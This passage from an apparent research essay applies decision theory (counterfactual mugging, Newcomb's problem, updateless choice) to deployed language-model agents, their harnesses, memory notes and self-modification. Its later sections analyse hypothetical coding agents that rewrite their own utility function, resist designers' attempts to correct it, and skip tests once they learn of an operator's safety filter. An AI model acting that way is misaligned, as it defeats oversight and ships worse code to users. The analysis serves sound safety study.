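| Don't look, take one box | $990,000 | $990,000 |
| Don't look, take both | $11,000 | $11,000 |

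Looking is not itself evidence about the box, so the first formula puts the chance of a full box at 50% for an agent that looks, whatever it plans to do next. The second formula puts it at 99% if the agent plans to take one box.

Both formulas lead to the same behaviour in this example. Once the agent has seen what is in the box, taking both is worth $1,000 more under either formula, so it would abandon the plan "look, then take one box". Everitt and colleagues allow only plans that the agent would carry out, and the best of these is to take one box without looking.

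The two agents act differently if we change the problem slightly, so that an agent can't avoid seeing what is in the box but can take $100,000 at the start and leave. Under either formula, an agent that stays will take both boxes. An agent that conditions on its next act values staying at $501,000, so it stays. An agent that conditions on its policy values staying at $11,000, so it leaves. The second agent's estimate is correct, because agents that stay and take both boxes average $11,000.

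Everitt and colleagues give their own example where the two methods disagree, and in it conditioning on the policy looks worse. A parasite makes people ill, which lowers their payoff by 10, and also makes them more inclined to pet kittens. The agent can pay a doctor 4 to remove any parasite, or it can stay away and perhaps meet a kitten. If it conditions on its next act, it values staying away at about -4.3, so it goes to the doctor. If it conditions on its policy, it counts its plan not to pet a kitten as evidence that it is healthy, values staying away at about -3.5, and doesn't go. However, this result depends on a meaningless extra action that the model includes after an infected agent falls ill. The policy has to match that action too, and the probability of a match is only one half, which makes illness look less likely. Without the extra action, the agent that conditions on its policy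 values staying away at about -5.1, so it goes to the doctor too.

Both formulas condition on the history h, so neither is updateless. In the mugging, an agent using either one refuses to pay after tails. An updateless agent would score each policy once, before the first act, and then follow the one with the highest score. In the looking example, it could use the right-hand column of the table, and it wouldn't mind looking because it would take one box even after seeing the million.

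### Learning from a predictor

Many artificial agents learn a policy by trial and error instead of calculating it. *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (Bell, Linsefors and colleagues, 2021) extends the Markov decision process so that the reward and the next state may depend on the agent's policy as well as its act. In one example, a self-driving car on trial chooses at random each morning between careful and aggressive driving. Other drivers don't know which it has chosen, so they treat it the same on both kinds of day, and the trial favours careful driving. If the manufacturer then sells cars that always drive carefully, other drivers learn this and cut in front of them. The careful policy therefore causes longer delays and prevents fewer accidents than the trial suggested.

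Bell and colleagues study value-based learners, which estimate the reward that follows each act in each state and increasingly choose the act with the highest estimate. In their version of Newcomb's problem, the predictor knows the probability p that the agent takes one box, and fills the opaque box with probability p. A full box is worth 10 and the transparent box 5, so taking one box averages 10p and taking both averages 10p + 5. The policy as a whole averages

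p × 10p + (1 − p) × (10p + 5) = 5 + 5p

The best policy is to always take one box, which earns 10. But whatever the probability p of taking one box, taking both earns 5 more than taking one. The learner's estimates reflect this, so it takes both boxes more and more often until p is 0 and it earns 5.

Their main theorem covers learners that eventually choose only the acts they rate highest and whose estimates become accurate for any policy they settle on. If such a learner settles on a policy, that policy is ratifiable, meaning that every act the learner takes under it has the highest expected reward given that the learner follows that policy. If the policy sometimes included a worse act, the learner would eventually rate that act lower and stop taking it. For the same reason, the leader in the commitment game would learn to play Up and get 2, even against a follower that reads its policy,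 although it would get 3.5 by binding itself to an even mix.

The theorem requires accurate estimates even for acts the learner has almost given up, so the learner has to keep trying them. If the learner stops exploring, a weaker condition applies, and only the acts it still takes have to be equally good. Always taking one box meets this condition, so a learner that stopped trying both boxes early enough could keep taking just one.

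Ratifiable policies can be poor even without a temptation like the second box. Suppose an agent meets an opponent that follows the same policy as it does. Each gets 2 if both play *a*, 1 if both play *b*, and nothing otherwise. Always playing *a* is ratifiable, but so is always playing *b*, because an agent whose opponent plays *b* would get nothing by playing *a*.

Bell and colleagues prove that a ratifiable policy always exists if rewards and transitions vary continuously with the policy, but a learner may never reach one. In Death in Damascus, an agent chooses between two cities, and Death, who knows the agent's probabilities, picks a city with the same probabilities. The only ratifiable policy is to choose each city half the time, and it is also the best policy. A learner that takes its top-rated act almost every time can't settle on an even split. A learner whose probabilities change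 smoothly with its estimates can do better. In a variant where the best policy goes to one city two thirds of the time, such learners reliably found that policy if they reduced their randomness slowly enough. But Bell and colleagues also prove that, in one problem with three acts and a single ratifiable policy, these learners almost surely never settle.

One remedy is to estimate the value of whole policies instead of acts. Bell and colleagues report earlier results in which learners that do this converge to the best policy among those they consider. The learner then has to try policies, which far outnumber acts, and others have to react to each policy while the learner is trying it. Bell and colleagues leave open how practical this is.

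### Why pay once the coin has landed?

Someone can accept every number in the mugging and still refuse to pay after tails, because the $4,950 is an average over two outcomes, one of which didn't happen. A commenter under *Counterfactual Mugging* replies that anyone who wants to be the sort of person who pays after tails has to pay after tails. That is true, but an agent that has already seen tails can ask why it should still want to be that sort of person.

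A symmetric version makes refusal look worse. Whichever way the coin lands, the predictor asks for $100. It then pays $10,000 if the agent would have handed over the $100 had the coin landed the other way.

| Policy | Result after heads | Result after tails |
|---|---|---|
| Always pay | $9,900 | $9,900 |
| Pay only after heads | -$100 | $10,000 |
| Pay only after tails | $10,000 | -$100 |
| Never pay | 0 | 0 |

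An agent that always pays does better than one that never pays, however the coin lands, so nobody can dismiss the paying agent as having lost a bet. But each payment costs the agent $100 and benefits it only in the outcome that didn't happen. The agent after heads and the agent after tails are in a Prisoner's Dilemma, and someone who thinks it is rational to defect in that dilemma can refuse to pay for the same reason.

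Wolfgang Schwarz accepts that rational agents can end up poorer than irrational ones. In *On Functional Decision Theory*, he holds that when both boxes in Newcomb's problem are transparent, the rational choice is to take both, since that guarantees $1,000 more, even though nearly everyone who irrationally takes one box leaves with $1 million. He is criticising Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, whose functional decision theory belongs to the same family as Dai's. They argue that a pattern of behaviour is rational if it is good for the agent. Both sides agree that people who take one box tend to end up richer, but they disagree about whether that makes taking one box rational.

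One can also accept the $4,950 as a reason to commit in advance and still refuse to pay without such a commitment. Nesov notes that an agent that knew of the arrangement beforehand could sign a contract to lose $1,000 if it refused. On this view, paying is rational because of the contract, and an agent without one should keep its money. Nesov rules out the contract by having the agent learn of the arrangement too late to sign one.

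Everitt and colleagues price such a contract in Newcomb's problem at $300,000, plus another $2,000 if the signer takes both boxes. If the agent can sign before the predictor decides, a causal decision theorist values signing at $700,000 and not signing at $501,000, so it signs and then takes one box. An evidential decision theorist would take one box without the contract, so it expects $990,000 and doesn't need to pay the $300,000.

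An agent that treats the verdict as advice about commitment, and can rewrite its own code, would keep its $100 after tails and then make itself an agent that pays in any later tosses. It disagrees with an updateless agent only about predictions that someone has already made. A designer who chooses the policy before the toss doesn't have to settle this disagreement, since on either view she should build an agent that pays. But she also has to stop the agent from reconsidering, because if it updates on seeing tails and can change its own instructions, it will delete the instruction to pay.

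### Whose beliefs, and from when?

Updateless choice depends heavily on the prior, since the agent keeps using the same probabilities whatever it sees. One commenter on Nesov's post imagines a second predictor, No-mega, that pays $10,000 to any agent that would have refused the first predictor's request. Suppose the agent will meet No-mega with probability q and the first predictor otherwise. A policy of paying the first predictor has an expected value of $4,950 × (1 − q), and a policy of refusing has an expected value of $10,000 × q, so paying is better only if q is below about 33%.

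Another commenter replies that No-mega is still very unlikely to exist once the agent has met the first predictor. But that reply changes the probabilities because of the meeting, which an updateless agent doesn't do. Someone else suggests that the two predictors are about equally likely to exist, but if the agent is equally likely to meet either, refusing is worth $5,000 and paying only $2,475. Paying is the better policy only if the agent's prior makes No-mega considerably less likely than the first predictor. There may be good grounds for such a prior, but the agent needs probabilities for every kind of predictor that might reward or punish its policy, including those it will never meet.

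A more ordinary problem is that people can lie about being the predictor. One commenter claimed to be the predictor, announced that the coin had landed tails, and asked every reader for $100. A policy of paying anyone who tells this story gains an average of $4,950 from each real predictor, counting both heads and tails, and loses $100 to each liar. The policy is profitable only if there are fewer than 49.5 liars for every real predictor, and there are probably more.

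The agent also has to settle which point in time its prior comes from. Suppose the predictor uses the trillionth digit of pi instead of a coin toss, with odd digits counting as tails. An agent that doesn't know the digit at the start gives tails a probability of 1/2 and adopts the policy of paying. If the digit is odd and the agent knows this from the start, the same policy is worth -$100, so it refuses. Dai's algorithm gets its probabilities for mathematical facts like this one from a "mathematical intuition subroutine", and *Towards a New Decision Theory* treats how that subroutine works as an open problem.

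A comment under Dai's post suggests that, on receiving an input, the AI should return what its creator would have entered for that input in a giant table, given unlimited time and computing power. This AI pays after tails, because paying had the highest expected utility for the creator when she wrote the code. Under this proposal, updateless choice is the same as a designer's choice of a row in the normal form. The prior is the creator's beliefs at the time she wrote the code, which may still be wrong.

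### Deciding early

Finding the best policy can be much harder than finding the best act. If a predictor rewards only one exact combination of instructions, backward induction no longer works as a shortcut, because changing one instruction in a wrong combination gains nothing unless it completes the right one. In the worst case, the agent would have to check every policy.

Bell and colleagues expect that real environments will mostly respond to an agent's acts, and that only some parts will respond to its policy. The agent could then fix in advance only the instructions that others are likely to predict. It could also wait for its input and then work out what the best mapping would have prescribed for that input, as McAllister's formula allows. But by then it may have learned something, such as the digit of pi, that it has to leave out of the calculation.

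Waiting is also risky if others can commit first. Suppose two agents have to divide 10. If neither insists on more than half, each gets 5. If one insists on 9, the other gets 1 by giving in, but both get nothing if it refuses or also insists on 9. An agent that finds the other already committed to 9 therefore does best by giving in. So each has a reason to commit first, even if this means deciding before it has thought the problem through.

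An updateless agent can try to deter such demands with a policy of always refusing them. Suppose a fraction q of its opponents insist on 9 without checking how it will respond. The rest predict its response and insist on 9 only if it would give in. Giving in is always worth 1. Refusing is worth 0 against the first group and 5 against the second, which averages 5 × (1 − q). Refusing is therefore better when q is below 80%.

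A policy of refusing has no effect on opponents who don't check the agent's policy, and these opponents do well against anyone who gives in. If the agent expects most of its opponents not to check, it gives in, which makes not checking more attractive to them. Two agents that both commit without checking get nothing. Updateless choice doesn't determine which should yield, because each evaluates its policies from a point before they meet, and neither has a better claim to have chosen first.

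## Does one fixed policy describe the AI agents now deployed?

The arguments about updateless choice assume that an agent has a policy to choose or keep. Most AI agents now in use run on a large language model, and their policies are fairly easy to locate. Training sets the model's weights, the numbers that turn any text into probabilities for the next token, a short piece of text. The software picks a token by a sampling rule, adds it to the text and repeats. A command to run a test is a string of tokens, so its probability is the product of the tokens' probabilities. If the model gives 0.9 to "run" and then 0.8 to "tests", it issues that command with probability 0.72.

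Write h for everything that has happened so far, and c(h) for the context, which is the text that the software assembles from h and passes to the model. The probability of an act a is then

π(a | h) = p(a | c(h))

where p comes from the weights and the sampling rule. If these stay fixed, and so does the software that builds the context, the formula covers every history, including those that never occur. It is a policy in the observer's sense, and a behavioural strategy, because the software makes a new random draw at each step. Two histories that produce the same context belong to the same information set. Karten, in *Continual Harness*, writes the acts of a game-playing agent in much the same way, as draws from the model given the current observation and what the agent has stored.

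### Prompts, tools and notes

An agent of this kind works in a loop. The model writes a command, and the software runs it and adds the output to the context for the next step. According to *Memorix* (2026), the software also inserts rule files, such as AGENTS.md, before the loop starts. A rule file in a subdirectory takes effect only once the agent opens something there, and ordinary files enter the context only when the agent reads them. The agent's actions therefore affect which rules it has seen.

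Files also connect one session to the next. Anthropic's *How Claude remembers your project* explains that each session of Claude Code, the company's coding agent, begins with a fresh context. Instructions written by the user and notes written by Claude carry knowledge between sessions. With Anthropic's *Memory tool*, developers can give Claude a directory in which it can create, read, change and delete files. In the game tree, writing a note is an act and reading it later is an observation. If a user or another program edits the note in between, the edit is a move by chance or by another player.

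An agent can behave differently after 50 sessions than in its first without any change of policy. Suppose a coding agent runs its tests 98% of the time when it has no notes. In 5% of sessions it saves a note that the tests are slow, and once the note exists it runs them only 40% of the time. After 50 sessions, there is about a 92% chance (1 − 0.95⁵⁰) that the note exists, and the agent runs its tests about 44% of the time. A developer who tried the agent only without notes would have measured 98%.

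*Memory-Induced Tool-Drift in LLM Agents* (2026) found that biased memories often made every model it tested use its tools worse, while neutral memories rarely did. *Governing Evolving Memory in LLM Agents* (2026) warns that an agent's behaviour can also move away from its original instructions as biases build up in its memory.

One fixed policy can describe some agents that keep learning. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) counts two standard learning methods, Q-learning and SARSA, as following a single policy. The learner's action in a given state changes with experience, but a fixed rule still maps its whole history to its next action. This description becomes less useful as the history grows to include other people. If a developer retrains a model on conversations with thousands of users, one policy can cover the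 old model and the new one only if its history includes all those conversations and its update rule includes the developer's decisions, which makes it closer to the company's policy than the model's.

### One set of weights, two scores

The software around a model, called a harness, determines what input the model receives and which tools it can use. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports two scores for the same OpenAI model on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of small games whose rules the player has to work out. The model scored 62.7% with a harness in which it carried forward only the notes it saved, and 99.9% with one that preserved its reasoning between requests and condensed long conversations. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that the weights are the same in both cases.

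In the formula, p stays the same and c(h) changes. A harness that discards reasoning gives the model the same context after histories that the other harness would distinguish, so the model has to act in the same way after all of them. It may also produce contexts unlike those in the model's training. OpenAI's *How two settings tripled our ARC-AGI-3 scores* attributes part of an earlier model's poor results to a harness that discarded its reasoning and cut off older parts of the conversation. OpenAI trains and deploys its models with their reasoning kept and long conversations summarised. The two scores for GPT-6 Astra show that a model's name does not identify a policy, but they don't separate the effect of missing information from that of an unfamiliar format.

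### What developers change after release

In March and April 2026, users complained that Claude Code had got worse. Anthropic traced the complaints to three changes.

| Dates | Change | What it altered |
|---|---|---|
| March 4 to April 7 | Default reasoning effort went from high to medium | How much the model reasons before it acts |
| March 26 to April 10 | A bug kept deleting older reasoning in sessions that had been idle for over an hour | What the model can still see of its own past |
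| April 16 to 20 | A new instruction told the model to be less wordy | The text at the start of the context |

The Decoder's *Anthropic confirms Claude Code problems and promises stricter quality controls* reports that Anthropic changed the reasoning effort because some users faced long delays. In *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, Willison (2026) quotes Anthropic's statement that the bug made Claude seem "forgetful and repetitive", and stresses that the models themselves were not to blame. Anthropic says that each change affected a different part of the traffic on a different schedule, so together they looked like a broad and inconsistent decline.

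The new instruction changed the agent's policy if "policy" means the map from a user's requests to acts, but not if it means the map from contexts to acts, since the instruction only changed the context. A user would normally mean the first, since she sees neither the instruction nor the deleted reasoning. Replacing the weights changes the policy under either definition.

A test result applies to the policy that was tested. According to InfoQ (2026), Anthropic's checks missed the problems partly because its staff used different builds from the public. The bug also appeared only in stale sessions, and the test suite was too narrow to detect a 3% drop in quality from prompt changes. Anthropic now plans to run broader tests on every change to the system prompt (the standing instructions at the start of the context), track versions more carefully and release changes gradually.

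### Agents that can change their own policy

An agent that writes its own standing instructions partly chooses how it will behave in later sessions. *Inside the Scaffold* (2026), a survey of the source code of coding agents, describes two that can do this. Cline has a tool for creating rule files, and Gemini CLI has one that adds to a permanent instruction file. Five other agents in the survey, including OpenHands, keep no memory between tasks.

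Everitt and colleagues analyse the extreme case of an agent that can replace its whole policy, or its utility function, at any step. Each of its acts has two parts, an act in the world and a choice of the policy or utility function for the next step. The agent adds the utility it expects now to the discounted value of what follows. They compare three kinds of agent, which calculate that later value differently:

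- A hedonistic agent scores the future with whatever utility function it will have by then.
- An ignorant agent scores the future with its present utility function, but predicts its later acts as if its present policy would stay in place.
- A realistic agent also uses its present utility function, but predicts its later acts from the policy it will actually have.

Suppose the coding agent has ten days of work left, each worth 6 under its present policy. It could rewrite its utility function so that every outcome counts as 10. It would then have no reason to test anything, and suppose it would ship untested code, which is worth 1 a day by the original function. Without discounting, the three agents would value the options as follows:

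| Agent | Leaves itself alone | Rewrites its utility function | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | 60 | 100 | Rewrites |
| Ignorant | 60 | 60 | Either |
| Realistic | 60 | 10 | Leaves itself alone |

Only the hedonistic agent has a reason to rewrite its goals. The ignorant agent has no reason to rewrite or preserve its goals, so it may damage itself by accident.

Everitt and colleagues prove that if a realistic agent starts with an optimal policy, every policy it later adopts by modifying itself acts as well as the first would have, judged by the first utility function. Their agents give every possible observation a positive probability, so adopting a policy that would act worse after some observation would lower the expected value by that probability times the loss. An optimal agent would therefore not adopt it. Hibbard's *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) had reached a similar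 conclusion for an agent that modifies itself only when it strictly gains by doing so. The newer proof also covers agents that break ties arbitrarily.

The guarantee holds only along the path the agent takes. A later policy may act badly in situations the agent should never reach, for the same reason that the coding agent's best ex ante policy can include a bad instruction for untested code. Within that limit, one initial policy describes a realistic agent, because replacing the agent's policy is another move in a larger decision tree.

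The same property makes a realistic agent hard to correct. If its designers gave it the wrong utility function, the agent has a reason to resist their attempts to change that function. If they meant the function to improve as the agent learns, the agent has a reason to turn itself into one that doesn't learn.

Nobody writes a value function of this kind into a language model, so none of the three agents matches a language model exactly. The ignorant agent's mistake is probably the easiest to make in practice. For example, a coding agent could save the note "skip the slow tests" to help it finish today's task, without predicting how it will use the note in later sessions.

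### Changes made before and after the policy is settled

Other people also change an agent's surroundings, and the result depends on whether the agent's policy can respond. In *Reasoning about Causality in Games*, Hammond, Fox and colleagues (2023) distinguish interventions made before the agents settle their policies from those made afterwards. To predict the effect of an earlier intervention, an analyst changes the game and then solves for the agents' policies. For a later one, the analyst solves for the policies in the original game and keeps them fixed when changing it.

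The coding agent's unreliable test passes 90% of good code and 20% of bad code, and running it lowers the reward by 1. The agent's best policy is to run the test and ship only if the code passes. The operator now adds a filter that blocks 75% of the bad code the agent ships and never blocks good code. A blocked release is worth 0 to the agent.

```
filter  - - - - - - ->  policy
   |                      |
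   v                      v
bad releases  <--------  acts
```

The solid arrows are always there. The filter affects bad releases directly, and the policy affects them through the agent's acts. The dashed arrow exists only if the agent can take the filter into account when its policy is settled.

| | Policy | Agent's expected payoff | Drafts that reach users as bad code |
|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | Test, ship after a pass | 4.1 | 6% |
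| Filter added, policy fixed | Test, ship after a pass | 5.0 | 1.5% |
| Filter added, policy adapts | Skip the test and ship | 5.5 | 7.5% |

With the filter in place, skipping the test is worth 7 − 0.3 × 0.25 × 20 = 5.5, more than the 5.0 from testing. The filter therefore cuts bad releases by three quarters if the policy is fixed, but raises them by a quarter if the policy adapts.

Freezing the weights doesn't guarantee the better result. If the project's documentation mentions the filter, a frozen model can read about it, conclude that testing is no longer worthwhile, and skip the test. Hammond and colleagues make the same point more generally, that the information agents have when they decide matters rather than the order of events. An operator who adds a safeguard should therefore ask whether the agent can find out about it.

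Hammond and colleagues also remark that the two kinds of intervention are essentially equivalent when there is only one agent and it has sufficient recall, a weaker condition than perfect recall. The filter example seems to contradict this. Its only agent has perfect recall, yet the two interventions give different results because the agent's best policy depends on the filter.

### How much does the agent need to remember?

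In *On Imperfect Recall in Multi-Agent Influence Diagrams*, Fox, MacDermott and colleagues (2023) explain sufficient recall using influence diagrams, which show chance events, decisions and payoffs as a network instead of a tree. The agent has a rule for each decision. An arrow links one rule to another if changing the first can change which version of the second is best. The agent has sufficient recall if these arrows never form a loop.

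Suppose a coding agent saves data in format A or B in one session, and in the next session writes a program to read it. The work is worth 10 if both sessions use A, 4 if both use B, and 0 if they differ. If the second session can't see which format the first one used, the best rule for each session depends on the rule for the other. An agent that uses B both times can't do better by changing only one session. If the first session leaves a note recording the format, the best rule for the second session is to follow the note, whatever the first session does. Given that rule, the first session should choose A. The agent can forget everything else about the first session.

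When an agent has sufficient recall, its designer can choose the rules one at a time, in an order that the arrows determine. Fox and colleagues note that a game always has a Nash equilibrium in behavioural strategies if every player has sufficient recall. If players are forgetful or absent-minded, the game may have no such equilibrium, though it always has one in mixed strategies.

The definition assumes that each decision has its own rule. Absent-minded agents break this assumption because several of their decisions share one. Fox and colleagues treat an agent as absent-minded if its policy depends only on the current state and stays the same over time. Two sessions of a language model that begin with identical contexts also share a rule. More generally, all of a model's decisions depend on the same weights, so training that changes its behaviour in one context may change it in others. The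 proof that choosing once is as good as choosing at every step requires that one instruction can be changed without changing the rest. A designer filling in a table can do this, but a developer training a model usually can't.

### Does training on whole runs produce an ex ante optimiser?

Developers can train an agent by letting it complete many runs, scoring each one, and making the acts in high-scoring runs more likely. This is the idea behind policy-gradient methods. If the model had a separate adjustable number for each act at each information set, and had perfect recall, the average push on the number for act a at information set I would be proportional to

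P(I) × π(a | I) × [Q(I, a) − V(I)]

Here P(I) and V(I) are defined as in the splitting formula, and Q(I, a) is the average score of runs that take a at I. The method is designed to raise the ex ante value of the whole policy, so rare situations have little influence on training. The model's behaviour in situations that never arise during training depends on how it generalises, because those situations have no influence at all.

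Training toward higher ex ante value doesn't guarantee the best policy. Suppose a coding agent rarely runs its test and usually holds the code back when it does. It then gets little practice at shipping after a pass. It also scores badly when it runs the test, so training makes it test even less often.

If payoffs depend on the policy itself, training can make the policy worse. In Bell and colleagues' version of Newcomb's problem, the best policy always takes one box. But under the current policy, runs that take two boxes score 5 more than runs that take one, so the standard update makes taking one box less likely, as happens with their value-based learners. Because the update is based on scores for whole runs rather than whole policies, it leaves out how the predictor's behaviour changes with the policy.

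Even a perfect training score wouldn't show how a model makes its choices. Where choosing once and choosing at every step are equivalent, training doesn't favour an agent that follows the best ex ante plan over one that works out the best act each time. The two agents would behave differently in a case like the counterfactual mugging, but training may include no such cases.

### Do language models act on their beliefs?

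To choose well at each step, an agent has to act on what it believes at the time. In *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested whether gpt-oss-20b, a fairly small OpenAI model, does this. The model had to collect a key, pass through a locked door and reach a goal on a 9 × 9 grid. At each step it saw the whole grid and whether it held the key, reasoned in writing, and moved one square. The main analysis covers 200 runs and 3,194 decisions.

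The researchers trained small classifiers, called probes, to read the model's internal activations and estimate where it "believed" it was, whether it had the key and whether the door was open. This gives a probability q(s) for each state s. They then inferred a value g for each state from the moves the model made. The belief–action gap for a move a is

the largest, over moves a′, of Σ q(s) × g(state after a′) − Σ q(s) × g(state after a)

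It is zero if no other move has a higher expected value under the decoded belief. The researchers measured it first by forcing the model to move immediately, before reasoning, and again after the model had reasoned.

| | Before reasoning | After reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Average belief–action gap | 0.467 | 0.268 |
| Uncertainty (entropy) of the decoded belief | 1.494 | 2.085 |
| Exact position decoded correctly, in states not used to train the probes | 34.8% | 13.1% |
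| Moves that the inferred values predict correctly, on held-out data | 29.2% | 45.2% |

After reasoning, the model's moves fitted its decoded beliefs better, even though those beliefs had become less precise. So the improvement doesn't seem to come from more precise beliefs about its location. But the size of the improvement is uncertain. Random guessing among four moves would be right 25% of the time, so the values inferred before reasoning were barely informative. Okcu and colleagues also fitted separate values for the two columns, and part of the fall in the gap may come from measuring it with different values.

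Their experiments on the written reasoning are easier to interpret. When they combined the grid from one decision with part of the reasoning from another, the model gave an average probability of 0.60 to 0.67 to the move that belonged to the borrowed reasoning, and 0.13 to 0.17 to the move it had originally made on that grid. This fits describing the policy as p(a | c(h)), since the model's earlier reasoning is part of its context. In three other cases, the model correctly described a direction as blocked but moved that way anyway.

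An observer can still say that the model has a policy, because a policy can include walking into walls. But these results are a reason not to predict the model's moves by assuming that it always does what is best given its beliefs. The study used one model and one grid layout, so how widely this applies is unknown.

The study also doesn't test whether a model keeps to a plan. Okcu and colleagues use "commitment" for the point in the reasoning after which the model's preferred move stops changing, typically about halfway through, but nothing binds the model to that move. The model saw none of its earlier moves or positions, so the experiment couldn't show whether it forgot or changed a plan, and the inferred values compare single moves instead of complete policies. To test planning, researchers could ask a model at the start what it would do in each later situation, then put copies of it in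 those situations and compare their choices with its answers.
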